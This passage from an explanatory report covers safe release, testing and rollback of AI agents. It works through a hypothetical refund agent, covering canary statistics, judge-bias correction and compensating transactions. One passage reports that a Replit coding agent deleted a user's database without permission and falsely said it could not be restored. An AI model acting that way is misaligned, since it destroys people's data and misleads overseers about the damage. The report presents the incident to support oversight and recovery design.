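where r is the loss per hour while the old configuration stays in service, t is the length of the stage in hours, p is the chance that the fix has a fault which the stage would catch, and H is the harm that this fault would do if it reached everyone.

Suppose the fraud costs €1,000 an hour and the canary takes two hours, so waiting costs €2,000. An engineer proposes a new paragraph of instructions for recognising the fraud. If the paragraph has a 5% chance of making the agent refuse honest customers, which would cost €100,000, the expected harm is €5,000 and the shop should run the canary first. Lowering the refund limit is a simpler change, and if it has only a 1% chance of causing the same harm, the expected harm is €1,000 and the shop should lower the limit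 for every user at once. It can then test the new instructions without hurrying.

These figures will be guesses during an emergency, but a shorter stage is a possible compromise. By the formula, a ten-minute canary would cost the shop about €170. It would miss subtle faults but catch a fix that makes every refund fail, and ten minutes would probably have been enough to reveal CrowdStrike's crash.

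The safest emergency changes are those the shop has prepared and tested in advance, such as a return to version 7, a lower refund limit, or a switch that sends all refunds to employees. After its outage, Cloudflare set out to add more switches that can turn off a feature across its whole network. Even emergency changes need a test in the sandbox, because an agent that suddenly loses its refund tool might still promise customers refunds.

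Employees also need access to the controls. Cloudflare's own security products protect its internal tools, so an outage can lock out the engineers who have to fix it. Only a handful of people used to be able to use its emergency routes, which it calls "break glass" procedures. The company has since built backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in a drill on April 7, 2026.

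Wider emergency access is risky because people who can skip the stages to fix a fault can also skip them to cause one. xAI's unauthorised prompt changes needed only one person. The shop could let any engineer on duty use the prepared switches alone, because those only reduce what the agent can do. It could require a second person for any new text, tool or permission. Each emergency change should enter the audit record immediately and expire after a set time, perhaps 48 hours, unless it has since passed the stages it skipped. When a temporary limit expires, the software should alert an employee before it restores the old limit.

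## How much evidence separates a good change from a bad one?

Suppose version 7 of the refund agent handles 80% of its sessions correctly and version 8 only 77%. At 20,000 sessions a day, version 8 would produce 600 more failures daily. A canary release should reveal the difference, but the measured percentages vary by chance, and version 8 may well look better for the first few hundred sessions. Statisticians have long had formulas for how many sessions the shop needs to detect such a difference. The evidence on agents is newer and more limited. It consists of simulations, tests on small models and recent preprints, several of them by a single author.

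### How long a canary has to run

To compare two groups of equal size, the shop needs this many sessions in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₇(1 − p₇) + p₈(1 − p₈)] / (p₇ − p₈)²

Here p₇ is 0.80 and p₈ is 0.77. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting differences in either direction (a two-sided test). The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (its power). The result is about 2,940 sessions per group. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a proposal for regression testing of agents, uses a one-sided test because the operator mainly wants to know whether the candidate is worse. That replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and reduces the requirement to about 2,320 sessions per group.

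Small falls take many sessions to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a fall from 80% to 79% would take about 25,600 sessions per group.

In a 1% canary, the other 99% of sessions serve as the comparison, so version 7's rate is known almost exactly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₈(1 − p₈) + p₇(1 − p₇)/99] / (p₇ − p₈)²

This gives about 1,560 canary sessions, or eight days at 200 a day. Splitting the traffic equally would shorten the test to about seven hours, but 2,940 customers would get the worse version instead of 1,560.

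Rare faults take much longer. If a harm occurs in a proportion p of sessions, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, the shop needs enough clean sessions to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 sessions, n is about 30,000 sessions, which would take the canary 150 days. For version 8's suspected fault, at 1 in 1,000, n is about 3,000 sessions, or 15 days. A session counts as clean only if someone checked it and would have noticed the fault. If the checks miss half of all faults, both cases need twice as many sessions and twice as many days.

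The calculation also assumes that version 7 never makes the same mistake. If version 7 makes it once in 1,000 sessions and version 8 makes it twice, the canary needs about 15,700 sessions, or 79 days, to distinguish them. Limiting such harms directly, for example with a cap on payments, is more practical than waiting for a canary to measure them.

### Testing both versions on the same requests

A replay can run both versions on the same recorded requests, which removes much of the noise because a difficult batch no longer counts against only one version. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply this idea at Amazon to check whether making a model cheaper to run also makes it less accurate. They adapt Quinn McNemar's 1947 test, which ignores every request on which both versions succeed or both fail. If the versions are equally good, each is equally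 likely to be the one that succeeds on any remaining request.

Suppose the shop replays 1,000 requests through both versions and the results differ on 100. Version 7 alone succeeds on 65 of these and version 8 alone on 35, so version 8's overall success rate is three percentage points lower. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 0.4% of the time. If the shop instead treated the success rates of 80% and 77% as results from two unrelated samples of 1,000, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time, and the test would be inconclusive.

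With 10% disagreement, the shop needs only about 870 requests to detect the fall, although it has to run each one twice. Kübler and colleagues found that they could use their test to attribute even a 0.3% drop in accuracy to real degradation. But they were comparing models with near-copies of themselves. A new model snapshot would probably disagree with the old one more often, and pairing would then save less.

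Kübler and colleagues explain that the same model can also give different answers to the same input depending on the hardware and on which other requests it processes at the same time, even at settings that should remove randomness. The shop should therefore first replay the same cases through version 7 twice and count how many outcomes change.

Bhardwaj estimates that a single check, with 100 runs for each of 50 test scenarios, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 a run. The estimate may be too low, because Bhardwaj's formula gives about 190 runs per scenario to detect a ten-point fall from a 90% success rate.

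Bhardwaj proposes comparing "behavioural fingerprints", which summarise features of each run such as the tools used and the structure of the output. In the paper's experiments, comparing fingerprints had 86% power, while comparing passes and failures had none. The experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each, so the tasks were probably much simpler than those in the cost estimate. Fingerprints show only that an agent behaves differently, so someone still has to decide whether it behaves worse. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) concludes that no comprehensive framework yet exists for managing random variation across an agent's prompts, models, tools and memory.

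Pairing isn't available in a canary, because each customer talks to only one version.

### Looking at the results every day

A conventional test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% only if engineers run it once, and few would wait until the end of an eight-day canary to look at the results. If they test at two evenly spaced points and stop at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 8%. With five tests it is 14%, and with ten it is 19%. The chance rises because the measured difference fluctuates as sessions come in, and each test is another opportunity to catch it at an extreme.

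Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that developers at Netflix repeatedly used canary tests meant for a single use. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compared a conventional test with one designed for repeated looks, checking both after every ten respondents in a simulated survey experiment with no real effect. Over 1,000 simulations, the conventional test produced far too many false positives, while the other test's false positive rate stayed below 5%.

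Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the results. The simplest kind fixes the number of looks in advance and uses a stricter threshold for each one. With five looks, for example, the shop could use a threshold of about 1.6% each time instead of 5%. Medical trials often work this way, according to *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023). The paper describes a more flexible kind for Adobe's testing service, called "anytime-valid", which would let the shop look after every session and stop at any point.

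*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) explains one such test as a series of bets. The shop replays requests on both versions and starts with an imaginary €1. Each time only one version succeeds, the shop bets half its money that it was version 8. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. The shop accepts version 8 if the money reaches €20. If version 8 is no better than version 7, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever reaching that amount is at most 1 in 20, however often the shop checks the results. Eight wins in a row are enough, but a single early loss raises the requirement to ten wins.

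When the shop bets half its money each time, the total tends to grow only if version 8 wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. To detect a smaller improvement, the shop has to bet less each time and collect more data.

ZayxShawn, an independent researcher, tried the betting test on small language models that solved school maths problems while another model proposed changes to their prompts. When none of the proposals offered a real gain, a simple rule that kept any prompt with a higher score made 13 to 21 changes per run. In a separate check, 72% to 100% of these changes brought no improvement, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points. The betting test accepted fewer than one change per run. The experiment used only 40 test problems and three to five repetitions, but theory predicts that the simple rule will fail this way when a program repeatedly chooses the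 highest of the same noisy scores.

A sequential test for harm may never end if there is no harm. Lindon and colleagues therefore added a second stopping rule, which ends the canary once any remaining difference is too small to matter. They also compare whole distributions instead of averages, because the average delay before a film starts on Netflix can stay the same while a few viewers wait much longer. The refund agent's average payment could also stay the same if it paid a few customers twice and a few others nothing.

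### Showing that a change does no harm

An ordinary test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two versions are equally good. Suppose version 8 gets 150 of its first 200 sessions right, or 75%, compared with 80% for version 7. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 11 points worse to one point better. If the shop released version 8 on the basis of this result, it would be relying on a test so small that it can easily miss a real drop.

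A non-inferiority test requires positive evidence that the candidate isn't much worse. Before the test, the shop chooses a margin, the largest fall it would tolerate. It accepts version 8 only if the lower end of the confidence interval stays above that fall:

lower limit of (p₈ − p₇) > −margin

The example fails with a margin of three points. If the versions are equally good, a 1% canary needs about 1,110 sessions for an 80% chance of passing a one-sided 5% test at that margin. A margin of one point would require nine times as many sessions, which would take about 50 days.

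Bhardwaj allows a third verdict besides pass and fail, "inconclusive". An agent that must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of 100 runs gets this verdict, because its true rate might still be below 85%. A 90% success rate over 200 runs is just enough to pass. If the verdict is inconclusive, the shop should keep version 7 but record the candidate as insufficiently tested rather than failed.

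#### Sessions that resemble one another

The formulas so far assume that sessions are independent. But one customer may contact the shop three times about the same parcel, and if the agent misunderstands the problem once, it will probably do so again. A standard correction multiplies the required number of sessions by

1 + (k − 1)ρ

where k is the number of sessions per customer and ρ is the correlation between them. With three sessions each and a correlation of 0.2, the canary needs 40% more sessions, or 11 days instead of eight.

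Repeated test runs have the same problem. If the shop replays 100 requests ten times each and the correlation between runs of the same request is 0.5, its 1,000 runs contain about as much information as 180 independent ones. It would learn more from running 1,000 different requests once each.

#### Many measures at once

The shop will also want to watch complaints, speed, cost, refund errors and other measures. If it tests 20 unrelated measures at 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Bhardwaj uses a standard correction, the Holm method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the first with 5% divided by 20, the second with 5% divided by 19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

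The problem reverses when a candidate has to pass a non-inferiority test on every measure, because each added test is another chance to reject a good candidate. One lucky result can't get a bad candidate accepted, since the candidate has to pass the other tests too. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) calls these measures guardrails. With ten independent guardrails and 80% power on each, a good candidate passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 98% power on each guardrail, which increases the canary from about 1,110 sessions to about 2,460.

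### Correcting for an unreliable judge

No employee can grade thousands of sessions a day, so the shop will probably use a language model as a judge. The judge may be biased towards the candidate. For example, if version 8 apologises more warmly, the judge may give it higher scores even when its refund decisions are worse. Grading more sessions would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

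Lonkar's procedure, Evidence-Governed Evolution, is designed to correct for this bias and for the number of candidates an operator tests.

1. **Set the rules.** The operator decides what must improve and by how much, and which abilities it wants to protect and how far each may fall. It compares the candidate with the incumbent to look for improvement, but with a fixed reference version to check the protected abilities.
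2. **Freeze the candidate.** Nobody may change it during the test.
3. **Collect fresh sessions.** The candidate and the comparison version handle n new cases, and the usual judge scores both. If the results influence a revision, the revised candidate needs another fresh sample.
4. **Check the judge.** On m other cases, the operator also scores both versions with a slower reference method, such as employees who don't know which version they are grading. The average discrepancy is an estimate of the judge's bias towards this particular candidate.
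5. **Calculate a cautious estimate.** For each measure, the operator subtracts the estimated bias and two safety margins from the measured difference.

L = D − √(2 ln(1/e)/n) − B − √(8 ln(1/e)/m)

D is the average difference in the judge's scores, which run from 0 to 1, and B is the estimated bias. The first square root accounts for chance variation in D, and the second for chance variation in B. To pass, a candidate must have an L that reaches the required improvement on at least one objective and stays within the tolerated fall for every protected ability. It must also satisfy fixed rules, such as limits on permissions, whatever its scores.

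The error level e shrinks with each candidate:

e = 3α / (π² j² R)

Here α is the error budget for the whole series, usually 5%, j is the candidate's number and R is the number of measures. The sum of 1/j² over all possible candidates is π²/6, so the total chance of ever accepting a bad candidate stays within 5%, even if the series never ends. The count doesn't restart after a rejection or rollback. With two measures and 5,000 cases of each kind, the margins are:

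| Candidate | Share of the 5% budget | Margin for the difference | Margin for the judge's bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 0.044 | 0.088 | 0.133 |
| 10th | 0.03% | 0.062 | 0.123 | 0.185 |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 0.075 | 0.150 | 0.225 |

If the shop requires an improvement of 0.05, its first candidate has to score about 0.18 higher than version 7, even if the judge appears unbiased, which is demanding for an agent that already succeeds 80% of the time. Much of the margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds even for the widest possible spread of scores. If the versions disagreed on only 10% of cases, an ordinary approximation at the same error level would reduce the first margin from 0.044 to about 0.011.

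#### What the simulation found

Lonkar tested the procedure only in simulation, with 3,000 campaigns per condition and ten candidates in each campaign. Every candidate had an equal chance of being beneficial (a true gain of 0.25) or harmful (a true loss of 0.10), and the required gain was 0.05. The uncorrected rule used the same test without the correction for the judge's bias. These are the results with 5,000 cases per sample:

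| Judge's bias | Campaigns where the uncorrected rule accepted a harmful change | The same for the corrected rule | Beneficial changes accepted by the corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 52.6% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 76.2% |
| 0.25 | 2,997 | 0 | 65.7% |

With a bias of 0.25, a harmful change looks like a gain of 0.15 and passes easily. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful candidates, so the uncorrected rule probably failed in every campaign where it could. With a bias of 0.10, the harmful changes seemed to make no difference, and both rules rejected them. The benefit of the correction therefore depends on the size of the bias relative to the true effect.

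The uncorrected rule accepted all the beneficial changes, while the corrected rule missed between a quarter and a half of them. With 20,000 cases per sample, the corrected rule also accepted them all. The spread in the last column is odd, because the corrected rule subtracts the bias, so the bias should hardly affect its power. The design as described implies an acceptance rate of roughly two thirds in all three rows, and each row covers about 15,000 beneficial candidates, too many for chance to explain the difference. Someone should check the simulation's code before relying on those percentages.

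The correction also fails if the operator checks the judge on unrepresentative cases. In another simulation, the judge's bias was 0.25 in the main test but 0.05 in the cases used to measure it. The corrected rule accepted a harmful change in all 3,000 campaigns, even with samples of 100,000. The shop could make this mistake by checking its judge on short, polite conversations when the judge is mostly wrong about long, angry ones.

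The amount of evidence required may be the biggest obstacle. In an example with three measures, Lonkar calculates that the first candidate needs 84,564 cases per measure to have a high chance of passing when its true effect exceeds the threshold by 0.10. Of these, 67,651 are for checking the judge. If employees supplied the reference scores for those cases at a minute each, they would need over 1,100 hours per measure.

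#### One budget or a fresh start each time?

ZayxShawn's test allows a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each candidate, so 100 useless candidates could lead to about five bad changes. ZayxShawn also tried correcting for the whole series, but the corrected test sometimes missed the one real improvement. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, agrees with Lonkar and applies one error budget to all changes to an agent's control code and prompts. But Sengupta left this test out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run.

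The shop could reasonably use both approaches. A separate 5% for each candidate is acceptable for wording changes that it can easily reverse. Changes that let the agent pay larger refunds should share one budget, because a mistake may cost money the shop never gets back.

### Small losses that add up

When an operator uses non-inferiority tests repeatedly, a series of approved updates can cause a large decline, because each new version may be slightly worse than the last. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for medical software that classifies patients, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The test allowed a fall of up to five points on each of two measures of accuracy. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measures swapped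 roles each time, so every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures declined substantially. Comparing it with every previously approved version controlled the decline. In a simulation where proposals alternately got better and worse, comparing updates only with the original version allowed later versions to lose most of the earlier gains, as long as they were still acceptable relative to the original.

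Lonkar's fixed reference has the same drawback for protected abilities, because it doesn't protect gains made since the operator chose it. The operator can replace the reference with a better version, but each replacement requires a "bridge test" against the previous reference, with its own tolerance. The largest permitted fall from the original is then the sum of all the tolerances:

maximum fall = candidate's tolerance + sum of the bridge tolerances

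If the shop replaces its reference four times, with a tolerance of 0.02 each time, and a candidate may be 0.03 below the current reference, the total drop can reach 4 × 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.11. An agent that started at 80% could fall to 69% without failing a test. The shop could avoid this by setting a limit for the total drop, such as 0.05, and dividing it among future replacements.

The sum is valid only if the shop measures the same thing on the same mix of cases each time. If the clothing shop starts selling furniture, its earlier results are no longer a fair baseline. The shop also has to run the bridge test to a replacement before the provider retires the reference's model.

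### Behaviour that nobody measures

Suppose version 8 starts telling customers that they have no legal right to return goods bought in a sale. It still pays every refund the shop's policy allows, so its success rate stays at 80%. It answers quickly and costs no more to run. With 20 million sessions instead of 20,000, the shop would know these figures more precisely but still wouldn't learn about the false legal advice. OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o had the same gap, since none of its measures covered sycophancy.

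Employees may find such behaviour if they read a random sample of whole conversations without a checklist. If the false advice appears in 3% of sessions, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it appears in 1 session in 1,000, the chance is less than 10%. The employee must also know enough consumer law to recognise the mistake.

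## What can a rollback undo, and what remains?

Suppose version 8 has handled 5% of the refund shop's sessions for six hours when an employee notices that it misreads the returns deadline. In about 250 sessions, it has issued 40 refunds, 12 of them wrong. The shop moves its pointer back to version 7 within seconds, and new customers get the old agent, but the money from the 12 wrong refunds is still in customers' bank accounts.

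Database researchers worked on this problem in the 1980s, and their methods are well established in ordinary software. The evidence on agents is weaker, consisting of proposals, preprints whose authors tested their own systems on small sets of tasks, and one company's account of a deleted database.

### After version 7 returns

The rollback leaves the following for the shop to deal with:

- Twelve customers have money that the shop didn't owe them. Others may have missed a refund they were due, and the payment log won't show who they are.
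- The 12 customers also have an email confirming the refund.
- The order database lists 12 orders as correctly refunded, and the accounts may already include them.
- Three or four sessions are probably still running on version 8, because each session stays bound to the version it started on. The shop has to stop them or hand them to employees.
- Version 8 saved notes on customers, and version 7 will read them.
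- Some people have acted on what version 8 told them. A customer who was wrongly refused a refund for a broken lamp may have thrown it away.

The manifest hash on each action makes the 250 sessions easy to find, but an employee would need more than 12 hours to judge them at three minutes per session.

### Gray's three classes of action

In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) divided a computer's actions by whether the system can undo them. A transaction that succeeds "commits", and one that fails "aborts".

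| Class | Gray's examples | In the refund agent | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Temporary files, intermediate messages | A draft reply | The system can ignore it |
| Protected | Database updates | The order's status | The system restores the old value from a log |
| Real | Dispensing cash, moving an aeroplane's wing | A payment, an email | Nothing has happened yet |

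For the last entry in the table, the system logs each real action and carries it out only after the transaction commits, because it can't undo the action. Each logged action has a number, so the system can recognise and discard duplicates if it restarts after a crash.

After a commit, the system can't undo even a protected action. It can only run a further transaction that offsets the first, which Gray calls a compensating transaction. For example, an employer that has underpaid someone makes a second payment. Gray compares this to bookkeeping, where accountants never alter an old entry but add a correcting one. The shop's 40 refunds all committed before anyone noticed the fault, so the shop has to run compensating transactions for the wrong ones.

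Most agents don't follow Gray's rule about real actions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that agent software typically treats each tool call as an independent operation and runs it immediately. The refund agent may pay a customer halfway through a session, before anyone can tell whether the whole session makes sense.

Restoring an old value can also erase later work. Suppose version 8 wrongly adds €80 to a customer's store credit, raising it from €20 to €100, and the customer then spends €30. If the shop restores the old value, the customer has €20 again and has got the €30 purchase for free. If the shop subtracts €80 from the current balance instead, the balance becomes −€10, so the customer owes €10, as they should. Gray recommended logging the difference for this reason, but wrote that nobody knew how far the trick would generalise. It doesn't work for a written note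 that two sessions have edited, because no one can subtract a sentence the first session added once the second has rewritten the paragraph.

Wrong information also spreads. Gray describes an early proposal for a database that would record which transactions used which values, so that a correction could reach everything that depended on the error. Another researcher showed that these records grow exponentially. The shop can trace which sessions read a wrong note, but not everything that customers and employees did as a result.

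### A saga for one wrong refund

A database can hold back its own changes until everything is ready, but a bank or an airline won't wait for a customer's session to end before committing its own changes. In Gray's example, a travel agent books flights, cars and hotels with separate companies. If the customer cancels the trip, the travel agent can't abort the airline's transaction and has to cancel the booking instead.

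In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem turned this into a general method. A saga divides a long job into short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and pairs each with a compensating transaction, C₁ to Cₙ. The job then ends in one of two ways:

- every step succeeds: T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ
- the job fails after step j, and the system compensates in reverse order: T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

The drawback is that other people can see each step as soon as it commits, so a customer may spend a refund before the system takes it back.

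For an €80 refund, the saga might look like this:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mark the order as refunded | Mark it as paid again |
| 2 | Pay €80 to the customer's card | Reclaim €80 |
| 3 | Email a confirmation | Email a correction |
| 4 | Save a note about the refund | Add a correcting note |

If the payment in step 2 fails, the program runs the first compensation and stops, and the customer probably never notices. The 12 wrong refunds are harder to undo because all four steps succeeded. The shop can still run the compensations in reverse order. For each refund, it corrects the note, then emails the customer to explain the mistake and say it will reclaim the money, so the customer can object before the money moves.

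Suppose the next compensation fails because the customer has cancelled the card. Trying again won't help, although it would if the payment service were only briefly unavailable. The program could offer another way to repay, such as a bank transfer. If that fails too, it needs to pass the case to an employee. Gray suggested that a compensating transaction might, as a last resort, send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

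In the meantime, the program must not run the one remaining compensation. If it marked the order as paid while the customer still had the €80, the order would show no refund, and version 7 might refund the customer a second time. The order needs another status, such as "refund disputed", that blocks new refunds until an employee settles the case.

Retrying an undo operation can also cause harm. The payment service might reclaim the €80 but lose its connection before confirming it. A second request could then take another €80. Gray requires every undo operation to be restartable, meaning that running it again does no further harm. The payment service therefore has to recognise and reject the duplicate request, as it must when a restarted session repeats a refund.

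The shop may decide not to reclaim some of the money. If the 12 wrong refunds average €80, they cost €960 in total. Reclaiming small sums from customers who have written confirmation of their refunds would take up employees' time and annoy those customers, some of whom might have a legal right to keep the money. Customers who were wrongly refused a refund should get priority, since the shop owes them money.

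### Designs that keep a way back

The shop could have made most of this easier before it released version 8.

#### Delaying what nobody can undo

Cordon, the system built by Chen and colleagues, applies Gray's rule to agents. During a task, Cordon keeps the agent's file changes in a separate copy and its messages and other outside actions in an outbox. When the task is finished, Cordon checks everything together, including which earlier results led to each action. It then either makes the file changes permanent and releases the outbox, or discards both.

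A check at the end of each session would have stopped version 8's wrong refunds only if it tested the returns deadline correctly. A longer delay before payment would also have given employees time to notice the errors. If the refunds were spread evenly over the six hours and the shop had held each payment for two hours, about 13 payments, perhaps four of them wrong, would still have been in the outbox at the rollback. Holding payments until the next day would have kept all 12 wrong refunds there.

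The shop also has to hold the confirmation emails, or it will tell customers about payments that it later cancels. Customers also wait longer for their money. Delays work best for an agent's final actions, because the agent can't use the result of an action that hasn't happened. Travel-booking software, for example, may need a flight's booking number before it can arrange the airport transfer.

#### Data that both versions can read

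Engineers usually make sure that a new version can read old data, but a rollback also requires the old version to read data the new version wrote. Version 8 stores a reason code with every refund. If version 7's control code rejects records with unfamiliar fields, it will fail on all 40 of those orders.

The shop can prevent this with an intermediate release that lets version 7 ignore a reason code, before releasing a version that writes one. If version 8 also stored amounts in cents, version 7 would read an €80 refund as €8,000. The shop should therefore write the amount in euros to the old field and in cents to a new one until it has removed version 7 for good, as with the fraud agent's two risk scales.

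An agent's written notes have no formal fields, so a program can't check their compatibility as easily as it can with structured data. If version 8 writes "RC4" to mean that a parcel arrived damaged, version 7's model may guess at the meaning after a rollback. The shop could require full sentences in notes, or label each note with the version that wrote it so that employees can find it later.

#### Snapshots

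A snapshot is a copy of data saved at one moment. Snapshots helped reverse a mistake in July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted, without permission, a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* reports that the agent wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. A Replit spokesperson told the publication that saved "checkpoints" had made it possible to reverse the deletion. Replit then changed the agent so that it searches the company's documentation before it answers questions about restoring data.

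The account of the recovery comes from Replit, but the case gives operators good reason not to rely on an agent's description of the damage. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the database by hand. An employee should be able to see the snapshots and restore them without going through the agent.

The refund shop would have little use for a snapshot of its whole database. Restoring the one from before the release would erase six hours of work, including about 4,750 sessions that version 7 handled, and would delete the record of payments that had actually been made. A consultant at PwC recommended a narrower option to IT Brew, in which a script saves an "undo file" with each important change. The file contains the original state or the exact operation that would restore it.

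#### Rehearsals

A rollback that looks simple can still fail. In Qin and colleagues' simulated robot experiment, about a fifth of rollbacks did not restore safe operation. The shop can rehearse a rollback in its sandbox to look for problems. It lets version 8 issue 40 test refunds, restores version 7 while a few sessions are open, and checks that version 7 can read every order and note. Engineers should make some compensations fail on purpose, for example by cancelling a simulated customer's card. They should also time employees as they find the 12 wrong refunds, since that will probably take much longer than moving the pointer.

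### Systems that undo an agent's actions

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified. The survey recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. An operator who discovers a bad record could then list the effects that need compensation.

#### Recovering files

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon's rollback on five prepared failures, in 15 trials total. They compared it with the Git commands many programmers would use to undo an agent's changes to their files.

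| Method | Median rollback time | Median number of leftover file differences | Trials in which work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.2 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11.0 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.3 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.7 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The two simpler Git commands left behind files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding a cleanup step removed these files, but the rollback still failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions. Git is designed to track source code, so it doesn't record everything an agent can change. This limitation matters much more to a user than the differences in speed. The test covered only files, so it doesn't show whether a payment could be recovered.

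A second test had 45 tasks in which individually ordinary steps led to a harmful result, such as an agent reading a secret and later including it in a message. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action every time. Methods based on existing defences stopped it in 14 tasks, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. The researchers wrote both the tasks and Cordon's rules, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears. Cordon did not noticeably reduce success on two sets of harmless tasks. When a person approved every risky action, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

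Cordon's guarantees end when an action leaves the outbox. After a crash, Cordon won't resend a message unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed, and it leaves uncertain cases for an audit or a compensating action.

#### Finding the right compensation

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) add sagas to existing agents. Their software logs every tool call. If a call fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally compensates for the completed calls in reverse order. To compensate for a call, it needs the name of the tool that reverses it, such as "cancelFlight" for "bookFlight", and the location of the booking number. It looks first in the tool's own description, then in the developer's settings. If neither contains the answer, it queries a language model.

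Two of the design's rules would cause trouble for the refund shop. If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, so an email tool with no listed compensation would count as harmless. Perera and colleagues acknowledge this is a simplification. RAC also stops at the first compensation that fails and reports an error. Stopping would be right if the shop couldn't reclaim the €80, because the order would keep its refunded status. But if the correction email failed first, RAC would never try to reclaim the money.

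Perera and colleagues report that on complex problems, RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery methods that rely on a language model, both in speed and in the amount of text the model had to process. These figures don't measure how often the compensations were correct.

One of the methods they criticise is SagaLLM, a 2025 system by Chang and Geng. It has a language model write the plan, choose the compensation for each step and find the necessary inputs, and the model can get any of these wrong. This is a particular risk for the refund shop, because if version 8's model misreads the returns deadline, it will probably also misjudge which refunds to reclaim. *POLAR* (2026) describes another approach, STRATUS, in which a separate undo agent keeps a list of executed actions and a severity score determines whether each group of actions stays or gets reversed.

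#### Building undo into the tools

An action can destroy the information needed to undo it. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for agents that work at the same time, therefore divides each tool into a part that saves this information, a part that performs the action and a part that can reverse it. For example, a tool that deletes a database would first copy all its tables and rows. Payments and external emails have no part that reverses them, so CoAgent blocks them until every agent ahead in its ordering has committed.

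CoAgent deletes the saved information when a session commits, which suits its purpose of resolving conflicts between agents while they work. The refund shop found its fault hours after most of the sessions had ended, so it would need to keep the information longer, perhaps until the payment dispute period ends.

Outside services could help by stating what they can reverse. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that each service return an "undo context" with its reply, containing the information needed to reverse the action and any deadline for doing so. If the payment service allowed cancellations for an hour and the warehouse for 30 minutes, the shop would have 30 minutes to undo the whole refund. Some services might reverse an action but keep the fee. The proposal is for future software and depends on many companies adopting it.

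#### The Five-Plane design

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) includes rollback as one of six ways to interrupt an agent. One layer of software decides what the agent may do, and four others enforce the decision on networks, identities, devices and data. A rollback uses the agent's current state, an earlier checkpoint, and a list of every action with side effects since that checkpoint. The software runs the inverse of each action that has one and restores the checkpoint.

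This places several demands on the operator:

- The agent's software must save a checkpoint before every action that takes effect. The cost grows with the amount of text the agent is working from.
- Every instruction with a side effect must come with a compensation.
- The operator must classify actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and explicitly authorise any in the last group.
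- If several agents have changed the same data, their compensations must not conflict. Tallam recommends detecting such conflicts but doesn't specify how.

Tallam admits that the classification leaves the problem to whoever writes the policy. The rule that permission for an action implies permission for its compensation is also questionable. The shop may let its agent pay a customer €80 without approval, but taking €80 from a customer should need an employee's consent. Tallam's tests covered permissions, the speed of decisions and the integrity of the logs, but did not include a rollback.

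### When the old version is unsafe

During the canary, returning to version 7 added little risk because version 7 was still handling the other 95% of sessions. Suppose instead that the shop had missed the deadline fault and released version 8 to everyone. Suppose also that version 8's newer model resists a trick that fraudsters had used to get refunds from version 7 without proof of a return. A rollback would fix the deadline fault but let fraudsters use the trick again.

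An old version can become unsafe in other ways. A new consumer law may have made its instructions illegal, or the payment service may have changed the calls it accepts. The old version may also be unable to read data that the newer version wrote.

In such cases the shop can roll forward, which means releasing a corrected version instead of restoring an old one. Version 9 might keep version 8's model and add a clearer sentence about the deadline. Like any emergency fix, it would still need at least a replay and a short canary, so the shop has to decide what to run in the meantime.

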